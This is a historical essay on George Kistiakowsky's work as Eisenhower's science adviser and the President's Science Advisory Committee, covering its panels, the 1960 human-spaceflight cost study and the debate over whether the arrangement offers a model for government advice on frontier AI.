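# George Kistiakowsky as Eisenhower's science adviser, and what that model suggests for scientific advice on frontier AI

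## Who Kistiakowsky was and why Eisenhower had a science adviser

George Bogdanovich Kistiakowsky (1900–1982) was a Ukrainian-born American chemist who advised President Dwight D. Eisenhower on science and technology from July 1959 to January 1961. He worked full time in the White House as special assistant to the president for science and technology. He also chaired the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC), a group of scientists and engineers from outside government that advised presidents from 1957 until Richard Nixon abolished it in 1973. Eisenhower had created the post and given the committee its place in the White House less than two years before Kistiakowsky arrived, in the weeks after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite.

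Governments now face decisions about artificial intelligence that depend on technical judgements few officials can make themselves. Eisenhower faced much the same problem with missiles and nuclear tests, and his way of getting advice is one of the better documented attempts to deal with it.

### From Kyiv to Los Alamos

Kistiakowsky was born in Boyarka, near Kyiv, into a family of legal scholars. He was still at school when the Russian Revolution broke out in 1917, and he joined the anti-Communist White Army. According to the National Academy of Sciences' short biography, *George B. Kistiakowsky*, the Bolsheviks captured him before he escaped to Germany. He took his doctorate in physical chemistry at the University of Berlin in 1925 and emigrated to the United States a year later. In 1930 he moved from Princeton to Harvard, where he was based for the rest of his career.

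Kistiakowsky first worked for the government on explosives. In 1940 James Conant, the president of Harvard, recruited him to the National Defense Research Committee, which organised civilian research for the war, and put him in charge of its explosives section. The laboratory that Kistiakowsky oversaw near Pittsburgh grew from five people in 1941 to 162 full-time staff in 1945. It worked on new explosives and on the physics of detonation, which at first had no obvious use.

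That physics mattered a great deal at Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the atomic bomb. The simplest design fired one piece of nuclear material into another, as a gun fires a shell. In 1944 physicists at the laboratory found that plutonium made in reactors contained too much of an unwanted isotope for that method to work. The alternative was implosion, in which explosives surrounding a sphere of plutonium squeeze it inward from every side at once. An ordinary charge could not do this, because its shock wave spreads out from the point of detonation and reaches the sphere unevenly. Kistiakowsky's division built explosive "lenses", blocks that combined a fast explosive with a slow one to reshape the wave so that it reached the core evenly. The cast blocks had to be almost flawless. He watched the first test succeed on 16 July 1945, and a bomb of the same type destroyed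 much of Nagasaki a few weeks later.

After the war he went back to Harvard, ran the chemistry department from 1947 to 1950 and advised the Department of Defense. He joined PSAC in 1957, and in 1958 he was a delegate to talks in Geneva with the Soviet Union on preventing surprise attack. Eisenhower appointed him special assistant on 15 July 1959, to succeed James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Kistiakowsky was the first research scientist to hold the job, as Killian was an administrator by training. He had also built weapons of the kind he would now be asked to assess.

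Kistiakowsky kept a diary for most of his eighteen months in the White House. It is the closest thing there is to a daily record of the job, though it is one participant's account of his own work. The Eisenhower Library's *Kistiakowsky, George B.: Transcript of diary, 1959-60* (2001) compares the typescript with *A Scientist at the White House*, the version Harvard University Press published in 1976. The book includes nearly all the substantive entries, but he left out a few short passages on intelligence and nuclear weapons for national security reasons, along with some unkind remarks about individuals.

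### Why the earlier committee failed

American presidents had used scientists before Eisenhower. During the Second World War Vannevar Bush, an electrical engineer from MIT, ran the government's research effort. He worked easily with Franklin Roosevelt but never did with Harry Truman, and he left office. The historian Alex Roland, in his introduction to Lester's *The Papers of the President's Science Advisory Committee, 1957-1961* (1986), describes what followed as a scattering. The armed services and the new Atomic Energy Commission set up their own scientific boards. By 1950 Washington had plenty of scientific advice, but most of it belonged to agencies with programmes to defend.

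The decision to build the hydrogen bomb showed how this affected a president. In the autumn of 1949, after the first Soviet atomic test, the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers recommended against rushing to develop the weapon. Their views reached Truman through the commission, and he ordered the work to go ahead in January 1950 without questioning the advisers himself. The physicist I. I. Rabi, one of those advisers, complained long afterwards that Truman had no scientists of his own who could give him an impartial picture. Rabi had been on the losing side, and a president can hear good advice and still reject it, but Rabi was right that Truman lacked direct access to the scientists.

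Truman then created a committee. In a letter of 20 April 1951, he asked Oliver Buckley, the president of Bell Telephone Laboratories, to chair a Science Advisory Committee of eleven (Truman Library, 1951). Its terms were broad. The committee was to give independent advice on how the agencies' defence research fitted together, point out problems that needed more attention, advise on using science in defence, and pass on the views of the country's scientists. It was to be available both to Truman, who promised to call on it "from time to time", and to the director of the Office of Defense Mobilization, the agency that was mobilising the economy for the Korean War.

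He hardly ever did. The committee sat inside the mobilization office, and Lester Roland counts several layers of bureaucracy between it and the president. He adds that the committee itself seldom volunteered advice. Its members nearly resigned together, but decided to wait and see how the next president would treat them. The first committee had distinguished members, a broad remit and a written promise of access, but it achieved very little.

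In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission stripped J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos and a member of Truman's committee, of his security clearance. An adviser on weapons needs a clearance to read the relevant classified documents, so officials who can withdraw it can effectively remove the adviser. The case split the scientific community. Killian later recalled widespread discouragement among scientists then working for the government, some of whom concluded that it was unwise to challenge military thinking.

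Eisenhower took office in January 1953 and showed some interest in scientists' advice. He had a panel under Killian study the danger of a surprise Soviet attack. But the advisory committee he inherited stayed where Truman had put it. When the Pentagon cut basic research in 1957 and the Air Force and Navy prepared to cancel about 600 projects, Rabi took the matter to the White House but received only sympathy.

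### Sputnik and the new post

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik on 4 October 1957. The satellite weighed 84 kilograms and did little except transmit a beep, but a rocket that could lift it could plausibly carry a nuclear warhead a very long way. The Eisenhower Library's *Sputnik and Space Race* describes the public reaction as fear, in a country where schoolchildren already practised air-raid drills. Eisenhower was calmer than most of his critics. He had secret intelligence, which he could not discuss publicly, suggesting that the Soviet lead was much smaller than the newspapers supposed.

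Each of the armed services wanted its own missile programme, and Congress and the defence industry had their own reasons to spend. As a former general, Eisenhower could discount a general's enthusiasm, but he could not as easily judge whether a particular missile would work. According to Roland, most of the people who came to him seemed to be pleading for some narrow interest, and the scientists seemed to him an exception.

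On 15 October Eisenhower met the Science Advisory Committee, which Rabi now chaired. The two men knew each other well from Columbia University, where Eisenhower had been president and Rabi a professor. Eisenhower asked whether the Soviet Union was pulling ahead of American science. Rabi answered that the United States still had advantages but that the Soviets had gathered enough momentum to overtake it. He added that many of the questions reaching the president had a strong scientific component, and that the president needed an adviser for them. Killian said the adviser would need a committee to support him. Eisenhower agreed to both. The idea seems to have been fairly new to him. Time's *The Nation Turnabout* reports that he said "I hadn't thought of that" when a reporter asked, a few weeks before the appointment, whether he might name a White House science adviser.

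According to the archives, Eisenhower appointed Killian on 3 November, and he announced it to the country in a broadcast four days later. On 21 November he moved the committee from the mobilization office to the White House, enlarged it and added "President's" to the front of its name.

*An Emerging Science Policy*, a report in the magazine *Physics Today* that December, mentions more ambitious proposals for a cabinet-level secretary of scientific research and for a single missile project modelled on the project that had built the atomic bomb. Eisenhower adopted neither. He gave the Pentagon's own missile director more authority, and he gave Killian the job of helping him follow the whole defence research programme and keeping rivalry between the services from harming it. Eisenhower said the experts on the committee would be "reporting to him and to me", so Killian was not their only channel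 to the president.

The Eisenhower Library's *White House Office, Office of the Special Assistant for Science and Technology* (1977) lists duties more modest than the far-reaching powers Time wrote that Killian had received. The special assistant was expected to keep the president informed about the agencies' scientific and technical programmes, give him findings and recommendations, try to anticipate where technology was going, be available to cabinet members, and maintain good relations with the country's scientists and engineers. None of these duties involved running a programme. A small professional staff served both the special assistant and PSAC. The committee nominated its own chairman and in practice chose the special assistant each time, so Killian and then Kistiakowsky spoke to the president both as a member of his staff and as the head of an outside committee.

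Wang (2007), in *Living in the shadow of Sputnik*, argues that Eisenhower favored one camp of scientists over another when he chose his advisers. Edward Teller, who had led the push for the hydrogen bomb, treated Sputnik as a military defeat and wanted a rapid build-up of thermonuclear weapons. Rabi and the moderates around him thought the country was still ahead and wanted money for basic research and science teaching. Teller's rhetoric dismayed Eisenhower, and PSAC came from Rabi's side. This makes it harder to call the committee simply impartial. Its members were not promoting a missile program of their own, but their views on the arms race suited a president who wanted to restrain military spending.

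The committee included people from industry as well as academics. *United States. President's Science Advisory Committee*, a reference page from the American Institute of Physics, lists seventeen members for 1957. Physicists were the largest group, and most members came from universities and research institutions, but the list also includes Edwin Land, who ran Polaroid; James Fisk of Bell Laboratories; and James Doolittle, a vice president of Shell Oil.

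### The question for AI

Which features of this arrangement produced good advice, and do the conditions behind them hold for AI built by private companies? Several features may have helped: a full-time adviser close to the president, a committee that could advise him directly, members who could read secret papers while earning their living elsewhere, and a president who wanted to hear from them. A government could copy the first three by order. The last is harder to arrange, and the experience of Truman's committee suggests that the others may be of little use without it.

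In this report, frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which only a few companies build. An evaluation is a structured test of what such a model can do or how it behaves. For example, testers might have a model try to break into a simulated computer network, or check whether it cheats on a task when nobody appears to be watching.

In 1957 the government was the customer for missiles and warheads and decided who could see the designs, even though industry and private organizations accounted for 70 percent of research spending by Eisenhower's figure. Doubts about applying the model to AI usually start from that government control and concern secrecy, speed and industry's stakes. A clearance let PSAC's members read what the government already held, but much of what an adviser would need to know about a frontier model is held by the company that built it.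 Missiles took years to go from design to deployment, while AI companies release stronger models every few months, and a finding about one model may not hold for the next. Many of the people who understand these models best work for or own shares in the companies that sell them, which makes it hard to find advisers who are both expert and disinterested.

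## How the adviser and his panels worked

The Eisenhower Library notes that the jobs of special assistant and PSAC chairman often overlapped. Kistiakowsky could hear a concern from Eisenhower, ask a few committee members about it, and personally take the answer back to the president.

Jerome Wiesner of MIT, who succeeded Kistiakowsky in 1961, divided the work another way at a U.S. Senate hearing. He said his predecessors had given the president confidential help on policy questions involving science, and had gradually begun to review and coordinate the government's research programmes in general. The second task was harder to do quietly, because the agencies had their own plans and budgets to protect.

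### Routes to the president

Neither Killian nor Kistiakowsky was personally close to Eisenhower, but both could see him easily, and both gave presentations to the Cabinet. According to *Presidential Science Advice*, Henry Simmons's 1975 memo for President Gerald Ford's staff, they also routinely attended the National Security Council, where the president discussed defence and foreign policy with his senior officials. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 443d NSC Meeting* (1960) lists the science adviser among those present at the 5 May 1960 meeting at High Point, an emergency bunker in Virginia.

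Eisenhower sometimes made other officials wait for his science adviser. In mid-1960 he asked the Pentagon for a full account of its space programmes. He told it to delay the presentation until Kistiakowsky had finished a related study of a reconnaissance satellite, according to the State Department's *Briefing Note for November 7 NSC Meeting* (1960).

The committee as a whole saw much less of the president. The Eisenhower Library's *U.S. President's Science Advisory Committee* (1975) lists meetings in every month except August, but only one a year with Eisenhower, in June 1958, May 1959 and July 1960. Otherwise the members relied on their chairman to pass on their views, though he sometimes took a panel's chairman with him to see the president. The committee's "direct access" was therefore mostly its chairman's, and its influence depended on how well he used it.

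### The committee and its staff

PSAC had eighteen members, each serving a fixed term. *President's Science Advisory Committee Members* (1958) lists professors, company executives and the heads of several scientific institutions, including Detlev Bronk of the National Academy of Sciences and Caryl Haskins of the Carnegie Institution of Washington.

Many of the members had worked together during the war, either at Los Alamos or at MIT's Radiation Laboratory, which developed radar. Simmons thought this was a major reason for the committee's early success. The men knew each other's strengths and weaknesses, and they broadly agreed with Eisenhower on the subjects he cared about most. A group like that can work fast, but its members can also share the same blind spots. Simmons was also writing after the committee had fallen apart, when the early years were bound to look good.

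David Beckler, the executive officer, ran the staff from day to day. He assigned staff members to the panels as technical assistants and coordinated the panels' work. The staff stayed very small. Wiesner told Congress in 1962 that the agencies had thousands of technical people while his office had "only a dozen or so" (testimony reprinted in Senate Committee on Government Operations, *Establishment of a Commission on Science and Technology*, 1963). He concluded that the office should make broad judgements about direction and leave detailed technical study to others. By then his office had succeeded Kistiakowsky's and had a firmer legal footing, so Kistiakowsky can hardly have had many more people.

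### From a question to a report

Small temporary panels, each studying one question, did most of the detailed work. In June 1958, for example, members of the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC) wanted a panel to quickly pull together what scientists knew about the physics of the upper atmosphere that mattered to the military (*Record of Action*, 1958). They agreed that its chairman should come from PSAC if possible, and that government researchers should take part so that someone could follow up the findings inside the Defense Department. They also asked for a better statement of the panel's task.

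A panel then consulted specialists from universities, industry and government, wrote a report and took it to the full committee. The special assistant usually sent the result to the department concerned, the president, or both. One panel, on solid rocket fuels, combined university chemists with senior chemists from companies working on the programme, a practice that raised questions about company ties.

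The President's Science Advisory Committee (1959) left a good record of this work in a now-declassified summary that Beckler prepared for Killian. It has 37 entries covering the eighteen months from November 1957. Most panels had four to ten members, though three people reviewed the Vanguard satellite project and fourteen studied how to improve the detection of underground explosions. Requests came from all over the government, as these four cases show.

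| Question | Who asked | Panel chairman | Time taken | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What scientific proposals could the United States take to a summit? | Secretary of state | Robert Bacher | 4 weeks | Proposals for more scientific exchanges and an international nuclear laboratory |
| Could anyone monitor a ban on long-range rocket tests? | National Security Council | Kistiakowsky | 12 weeks | Launches were detectable, but military and peaceful rockets were hard to tell apart |
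| Were the Voice of America's technical plans sound? | Director of the US Information Agency | Dr Radford | 3 to 4 months | Generally yes |
| Should the government pay for a new particle accelerator? | Eisenhower | Emanuel Piore | About 16 months | Eisenhower approved one at Stanford |

The committee could also choose its own subjects, and some panels kept reporting for as long as a programme lasted. The ballistic missile panel, which Kistiakowsky chaired before he became special assistant, finished an analysis of the missile programme on 4 March 1958. Killian sent it to Eisenhower four days later, and he and Kistiakowsky met the president to discuss missiles on 10 March. The secretary of defense did not receive his copy until 18 March. The panel reported again in July and December, and in April 1959 after visiting the contractor for the Titan missile.

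A study could also go to the department concerned before it went to the president. A consultant's study of how vulnerable the United States would be to Soviet attack went first to PSAC, which endorsed it, and then to the secretary of defense and his deputy for discussion. Killian presented it to the president only after that. A panel on submarine warfare sent its report to the Navy, which returned detailed and mostly favourable comments within a month. Three committee members who had reviewed that report then prompted a larger study, in which 40 scientists and engineers concluded that the Navy could watch for submarines across whole areas of ocean.

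The Eisenhower Library estimates that about half the panels' studies dealt with national security. The share was probably higher at first. At least 24 of the 37 entries in Beckler's summary concern weapons, military programmes or arms control, including the panels on a nuclear test ban. Other work covered science teaching, the translation of foreign research, and food. Kistiakowsky's diary, *A Scientist at the White House* (1976), discusses the cranberry controversy of 1959, when the government warned shoppers shortly before Thanksgiving that some of the crop might contain traces of a weedkiller. The Eisenhower Library's *Kistiakowsky, George (OH-412)* (1987) describes an interview seventeen years after the controversy in which he was still being asked about it.

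### Budgets and the Federal Council

Much of the adviser's influence on the agencies came through their budgets. In November 1958 Killian's staff consulted individual PSAC members and wrote a paper on the technical choices in the next defence budget. It covered the bomber and missile force, the defence of that force and of the country, and the army and navy. The paper went to Eisenhower, the budget director and the president's national security assistant while they were still deciding what to fund. The accelerator study also came out of a discussion of defence spending, in which Eisenhower picked out one item and suggested that someone review it.

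Kistiakowsky's third role was chairman of the Federal Council for Science and Technology, which was meant to let government agencies plan research together and manage it better. Eisenhower had suggested that PSAC look at how the government could strengthen American science, and a panel of eight under Piore took up the question. The committee's report, published in December 1958, recommended creating the council. Eisenhower set it up and named his science adviser as chairman on 13 March 1959, so Kistiakowsky inherited the job when he became adviser that July.

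Unlike PSAC, the council consisted of senior officials from agencies that paid for research. Its committees compared the agencies' work on subjects such as oceanography, new materials and high-energy physics. According to Kistiakowsky's diary, the council met on 25 January 1960 and discussed how far the government, and the Commerce Department in particular, should support scientific research.

The council gave the adviser regular contact with the people who ran the programmes, which a committee of outsiders could not provide. It also put Kistiakowsky in an awkward position, because as chairman he was to some extent promoting programmes that several agencies shared while also acting as an impartial adviser. Simmons argued that the White House science office lost credibility under President Kennedy, when it was larger and had more formal authority, because it tried to do both.

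### What the adviser could not do

Presidents' science advisers in this period had no statutory authority, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)* (2017). PSAC had no operating responsibilities either. Kistiakowsky could not order the Air Force to cancel a missile, refuse a laboratory permission to run a test, or strike an item from a budget, so he had to persuade someone who could.

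Sometimes presenting a panel's recommendations to senior officials was enough to get them accepted. In April 1959 Killian took the recommendations of two panels on detecting nuclear tests to the deputy secretary of defense and the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission. Both officials agreed to carry them out, and the Defense Department accepted responsibility for doing so.

The panels' advice had little effect when a department did not want to listen, as happened with the nuclear-powered aircraft. In February 1958 a PSAC panel under Bacher reported that existing technology could not meet the Air Force's requirements for the aircraft, and recommended concentrating on a reliable reactor first. Two earlier reviews, one of them by an Air Force board, had also found the requirements unachievable. The Defense Department then reconvened the panel under its own authority and received a similar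 report. Yet Kistiakowsky's office was still collecting papers on the programme's budget and management problems in November 1960. The missile panel's 1958 recommendation to keep the Thor missile and drop the very similar Jupiter also failed, and the United States deployed both.

An adviser on AI with the same powers could warn a president that a new model was dangerous, but could not delay its release. The warning would have an effect only if the president were able and willing to act on it.

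### The 1960 panel on human spaceflight

In May 1960 NASA, which the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC) had helped design two years earlier, sent the Bureau of the Budget its request for the 1962 fiscal year. According to the editorial note with PSAC's *Report of the Ad Hoc Panel on Man-in-Space* (1960), Eisenhower learned from this request that NASA planned to land people on the Moon. He asked Kistiakowsky to find out the programme's goals, missions and costs.

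Kistiakowsky gave the question to a panel of six under Donald Hornig, a chemistry professor at Brown University. Hornig, another of Kistiakowsky's wartime connections, had worked on the explosive lenses at Los Alamos. Douglas Lord, from Kistiakowsky's staff, was the panel's technical assistant.

NASA cooperated fully. Its officials briefed the panel on the Saturn rocket, then under development, and on the larger vehicles that might follow. The panel thought the agency's schedules and costs were as realistic as possible. Since NASA's plans stopped at 1970, the panel had to extend them itself, and it warned that the results were crude. It could question NASA's figures, but it had no other source for most of them.

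The panel first asked whether science required people in space, and thought it did not, at least for the time being. Instruments could do most of what an astronaut's senses could, and scientists on the ground could make the decisions with the help of computers. Unmanned craft could also fly much earlier and did not have to be nearly as reliable, so researchers could repeat their observations and learn from failures. The panel accepted that there were emotional and national reasons for sending people, but said it could not assess those on technical grounds.

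The panel then estimated the cost. Saturn was too small to land a crew on the Moon and bring it back, so the panel based its calculation on Nova, a much larger rocket that was only a tentative design. It used a rule of thumb that the cost of a rocket programme is roughly proportional to the weight of the vehicle and its payload without fuel. Nova would weigh about six times as much as Saturn. The panel agreed with NASA that some of the engineering would carry over, but it would not go below a factor of four. It assumed that Nova would follow the same course as Saturn seven years later, so it moved Saturn's yearly costs forward seven years and multiplied them by four for a low estimate and by six for a high one.

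The panel estimated that, in 1961 dollars, Saturn would cost $8 billion through 1975 and Nova $25.5 billion to $38 billion, for a total of $33.5 billion to $46 billion. Nova's figures are less than four to six times Saturn's because the panel counted costs only through 1975, about when it thought a first landing might be possible. By comparison, Project Mercury, which aimed to put one astronaut into Earth orbit, would cost about $350 million. NASA's head, Keith Glennan, had put the Moon programme at $15 billion that November, according to *Chariots for Apollo*, a history of the lunar spacecraft.

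Hornig's panel dated its report 16 December, and Kistiakowsky presented it to the National Security Council four days later. The State Department's *Briefing Note for the December 20 NSC Meeting* (1960) lists him second on the agenda item, after NASA. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 470th NSC Meeting* (1960) records that Glennan and his deputy described their plans, and that Eisenhower said he had a thousand questions. He was not prepared to support spending $2.4 billion a year on space by 1970, and he did not want the country to develop a "Sputnik complex".

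Kistiakowsky did not speak until then. He warned that the budget director, Maurice Stans, would find his news especially unpleasant. He said the panel could not justify the programme on scientific grounds, only by national prestige or an urge to explore like Columbus's. Eisenhower replied that, like Queen Isabella, "we were hocking our jewels". Kistiakowsky then showed the cost charts. Two of the component figures in the minutes look like typing errors, but the totals match the panel's.

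Later in the discussion Kistiakowsky went further than the panel had, adding a political judgement to the cost estimates. He said the space programme owed much of its purpose to the Cold War, and that if people could learn to judge a country's science by other achievements, the government could slow the programme without political harm. Eisenhower said he saw no scientific or psychological reason to continue putting people in space after Mercury, and called a man on the Moon "sheer Buck Rogers fiction", after the comic-strip space hero.

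The formal decision was much milder. The council agreed that NASA needed to do more testing to find out whether there were valid scientific reasons for going beyond Mercury. In *The Evolution of U.S. Space Policy and Plans*, the space historian John Logsdon writes that this left NASA with a plan whose main project the White House had not approved.

The panel's effect is hard to judge. Eisenhower had objected to the cost before he heard its findings, and Glennan told the same meeting that he had already decided against a full programme beyond Mercury. But the panel did give the president a price for the whole undertaking and told him clearly that science alone did not require it. His national security assistant said he had not realised before that meeting that scientists felt this way.

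The decision lasted five months. On 12 April 1961 the Soviet Union put Yuri Gagarin into orbit, and on 25 May Kennedy asked Congress for a Moon landing before the end of the decade. The report he acted on argued that a success in space could be worth having for prestige even if its scientific value was marginal, so he could accept everything Hornig's panel had said about science and still choose to go.

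The panel's forecasts held up less well. Astronauts landed on the Moon in July 1969, about six years earlier than the panel had expected, and the Apollo programme cost roughly $25 billion, well below the panel's range and well above Glennan's figure. NASA sent a small landing craft down from lunar orbit and had it rejoin the main ship there, a method that was not among the three the panel had considered. Simmons writes that Wiesner and PSAC opposed this method and wanted to assemble a large spacecraft in Earth orbit, but they lost the argument.

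## Was Eisenhower's science advice a model or an exception?

The panel on human spaceflight answered the question Eisenhower had asked, and Kennedy reversed the resulting decision within months. Some historians look at this kind of record and see PSAC as a good arrangement that later presidents neglected, while others see a few unusual years in which a cautious president, an alarmed public and a small group of physicists happened to want many of the same things.

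### The case for a model

Alex Roland, in his introduction to Lester's collection of the committee's papers, calls PSAC under Eisenhower "the clearest example of scientific advice at its best and most effective". He thinks it probably had more influence on the president than any other institution of government. In his account, Eisenhower trusted the members because they were competent, responsible and apolitical, and in return they gave him the most impartial advice they could. Roland admits that they made mistakes and sometimes disagreed, and that they were more self-serving when the subject was science policy itself. He was also general editor of the series that published the papers, so he had some reason to stress their importance.

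Eisenhower agreed with him. *Science under the Trump Administration in Historical Perspective, Part I* (Wang, 2018) quotes his memoirs, where he wrote that appointing Killian and then Kistiakowsky "worked out wonderfully". He credited his "wizard" with explaining problems as specific as how to get rid of the heat on a missile's nose cone, and with helping him keep space from becoming a race. He wrote that any president without such help would be "to a certain extent, disabled". Killian recalled in his memoir that he visited Eisenhower in hospital a few months before Eisenhower died in 1969. Eisenhower asked about "my scientists" and said they were one of the few groups in Washington who seemed to be there to help the country and not themselves.

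Kistiakowsky's diary shows that the warmth was mutual and that his admiration for the president grew. His publisher says he tried to provide dispassionate analysis while holding "strong ideas and passionate beliefs" of his own. These accounts are good evidence that the two men trusted each other, but much weaker evidence that the advice was right, because they come from the people who gave and received it.

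The historian Zuoyue Wang gives a more specific reason to value the committee. The publisher's summary of Wang's *In Sputnik's Shadow* (2009) describes members who were as ready to tell a president what technology could not do as what it could, an attitude Wang calls technological scepticism. This was useful because most people who brought Eisenhower a technical plan wanted him to pay for it, and because exaggerated claims were common after Sputnik, including from some scientists. In *Science and Technology for Every Man, Woman, and Child*, a review of the book, Hamblin (2010) notes that this scepticism also explains why the committee got on so well with a president who disliked large defence budgets.

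The committee's doubts about the Jupiter missile and the Moon programme fit Wang's description. But its members seem to have been less sceptical about spending on research at universities, where many of them worked. Federal funding of universities rose from $127 million in 1957 to $564 million in 1964, according to figures Hamblin takes from Wang's book. Donald Hornig, who chaired the spaceflight panel and later became President Johnson's science adviser, joked that if the trend had continued, every man, woman and child would have been doing research. Hamblin writes that PSAC was instrumental in the increase.

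### The results of 1958

The strongest evidence for the favourable view is what Eisenhower did in the year after Sputnik. Roland credits the scientists' advice with much of the following:

- **The Advanced Research Projects Agency.** Eisenhower created it in January 1958 to run the space programme temporarily, and later to take over early research on the most speculative weapons from the armed services.
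- **NASA.** He asked Congress for a civilian space agency built around an existing aeronautics committee. He and the scientists both wanted to keep the military from dominating space.
- **A director of defence research and engineering.** The Defense Reorganization Act put one official in charge of science and technology across the Pentagon.
- **The National Defense Education Act.** This greatly increased federal money for higher education in science and technology.

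NASA and the research agency, now called DARPA, still exist. Few advisory committees can point to anything comparable from their first year.

PSAC's role in causing this is harder to judge. The committee had been in the White House for only a few weeks when Eisenhower created the research agency, and he had wanted throughout his presidency to limit rivalry between the services. The scientists could help him design the new offices and defend them on technical grounds, but they did not have to persuade him that the services needed restraining. Sputnik also gave Congress a reason to act quickly.

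Some of the changes also benefited scientists. Herbert York, a PSAC member, became the research agency's first chief scientist and then the Pentagon's first director of research. These appointments support Roland's remark that the scientists were more self-serving on science policy, though both jobs needed someone with his knowledge.

By the summer of 1958 these changes were in place, and PSAC spent more of its time on weapons and arms control. Roland writes that the scientists made "little tangible progress" there towards the safer world Eisenhower wanted. They could not agree, above all on whether the United States could verify a ban on nuclear tests. So the committee's clearest successes came in its first months, when the shock of Sputnik was greatest. A sceptic would expect the same pattern if that shock was the main cause of the successes.

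### The case for an exception

Pielke and Klein (2009) argue in *The Rise and Fall of the Science Advisor to the President* that science advisers had great influence only briefly, and that scientists have since turned those years into a myth. They drew on interviews with seven advisers who served presidents from Johnson to George W. Bush. They quote an estimate that Eisenhower saw more scientists in the two weeks after Sputnik than in the whole year before.

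Leading scientists had been expecting such an opportunity. In 1950 Killian and Lee DuBridge, then head of the California Institute of Technology, told a government consultant that there was no point in planning a wartime-style science organisation yet, because they thought one would form around the leading scientists almost by itself when the crisis came. According to a draft history in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, Eisenhower wanted to use the new office visibly to reassure the public that the missile and space programmes were in firm hands, so part of the committee's early prominence was public relations.

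Pielke and Klein also question whether Eisenhower treated scientists as well as the myth suggests. In his first year, his commerce secretary dismissed Allen Astin, the director of the National Bureau of Standards, after the bureau found that a commercial battery additive did not work. The secretary reinstated him after a public outcry. The following year, the government revoked Oppenheimer's security clearance. Both cases predate PSAC, so they do not count against the committee. If anything, they suggest that Eisenhower's respect for scientific advice was partly due to the people and arrangements of 1957.

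Sceptics also cite Eisenhower's farewell address, in which he warned that public policy could become the captive of a "scientific-technological elite". According to Wang, Eisenhower took pains to tell his science advisers that he had not meant them, but the scientists who were pressing for more bombs. That is a fair account of his intentions, but it also shows how much his good opinion of scientists depended on which scientists they were.

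### A narrow circle

PSAC's membership supports the complaint that it drew on too narrow a group. Its first three chairmen came from two neighboring universities, MIT and Harvard. Edward David, Nixon's second science adviser, told Pielke and Klein that he had been the first doctoral student of Wiesner, Kennedy's adviser. AIP's membership list includes no women. The committee had no social scientist until 1968, when Herbert Simon, who was also a founder of AI research, joined. Resentment over the narrow membership outlasted the committee. In August 1974, Whitehead (1974), an aide in Ford's White House, asked colleagues to invite people from beyond the "academic physicist-dominated science establishment" to a meeting with the new president.

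David Beckler, who ran the committee's staff, thought its narrowness had been useful. In his view, the early members worked as an unusually effective team, while the later, more varied committee became a collection of experts who each spoke for a specialty. He may be right that variety made the committee slower to agree. But variety can hardly be the main reason presidents lost interest, because the social scientists arrived only at the end of the Johnson years, when relations were already poor.

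### Political judgement in technical advice

While the committee was still at work, the political scientist Robert Gilpin made a deeper criticism in *American Scientists and Nuclear Weapons Policy* (1962), which traced scientists' quarrels over nuclear weapons since the Second World War. Levine's review, in *Mixing Science with Politics* (1962), describes the three schools Gilpin identified, each of which claimed to speak for objective truth. Edward Teller and his allies thought the United States had to build up its own deterrent. Oppenheimer and Hans Bethe accepted deterrence reluctantly and kept looking for international controls. A third group, around the chemist Linus Pauling, put control before everything else.

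Gilpin concluded that scientists could not in practice separate technical analysis from political choice. An adviser has to decide which risks to examine and how much uncertainty to tolerate, and those decisions depend partly on what he wants to happen. Herman Wolk, a historian at Strategic Air Command headquarters, made the same point in *Scientists, Politics, and the Bomb* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1962). He observed that scientists in the test-ban dispute agreed that the Soviet Union could muffle small underground explosions, but Bethe and Teller disagreed about whether it would cheat.

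Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist known for his work at the RAND Corporation, made a related charge in *Foreign Affairs* in 1963, arguing that physicists were presenting strategic judgements as if they followed from physics. A physicist could know how a warhead works without knowing how an enemy would respond to it, and Wohlstetter thought the enemy's response required a separate kind of study. RAND sold that kind of study, chiefly to the Air Force, so he too had a professional interest in the argument.

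The critics had political views of their own. Levine admired Gilpin's book but complained that Gilpin plainly leaned towards Teller's side on the test ban and never admitted it. This strengthens Gilpin's general point about hidden political judgements, since he left his own unstated.

Gilpin wanted governments to keep consulting scientists, but with both sides recognising that an adviser speaks partly as an expert and partly as a well-informed citizen. Hornig's spaceflight panel came close to this when it left the question of prestige to others. Kistiakowsky was less strict when he presented the panel's report, but his listeners could easily tell his remarks about the Cold War from the panel's findings about rockets.

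*Strange Stability*, a recent book by the Harvard historian of science Benjamin Wilson, questions the advisers' independence as well as their objectivity. Wilson discusses it in the Harvard Gazette's *Cold War arms-control pioneers perhaps weren't peacemakers we thought they were* (2025). The book is about the wider group of scientists and strategists who created the field of arms control. They aimed for "strategic stability", a condition in which neither side would gain by striking first, and dismissed disarmament as impossible to verify and dangerous if one side secretly rearmed. That position suited the weapons contractors and other powerful institutions that Wilson says they represented. He adds that they always argued for more research and development.

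Wilson's claim about the group does not settle what any particular PSAC panel did, and an argument that suits the person making it can still be correct. But the claim does suggest another reading of Wang's evidence. The report on the nuclear-powered aircraft rejected the Air Force's requirements, which Wang could cite as restraint, but it also recommended work on the reactor, which Wilson could cite as a call for more research.

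In *Strange Stability*, Matias (2026) applies Wilson's history to AI. Matias, who campaigns for independent testing of technology, suspects that some prominent people who warn of future AI catastrophes are seeking the influence and job security that Cold War physicists enjoyed. He adds that his own call for independent evaluation is also an argument about who should get paid, which is the kind of admission Gilpin asked for. He draws on a review of Wilson's book that points out that nuclear weapons are so rarely used that officials must rely on experts' forecasts. Many people already use AI, by contrast, so testers can check many claims about how it behaves. But they cannot check claims about dangers that would come only from more capable models, and a government would again depend heavily on forecasts for those.

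### What the two sides dispute

Roland and the sceptics agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Roland writes that the country has not seen such a collaboration between a president and scientists "before or since". He, Pielke and Klein all accept that Eisenhower listened more than his successors did, and that the decline began long before Nixon abolished PSAC. PSAC's founders did not claim that advice to a president could be purely technical. Rabi, who had suggested to Eisenhower that he appoint a science adviser, said that such advice had to translate scientific developments into political terms.

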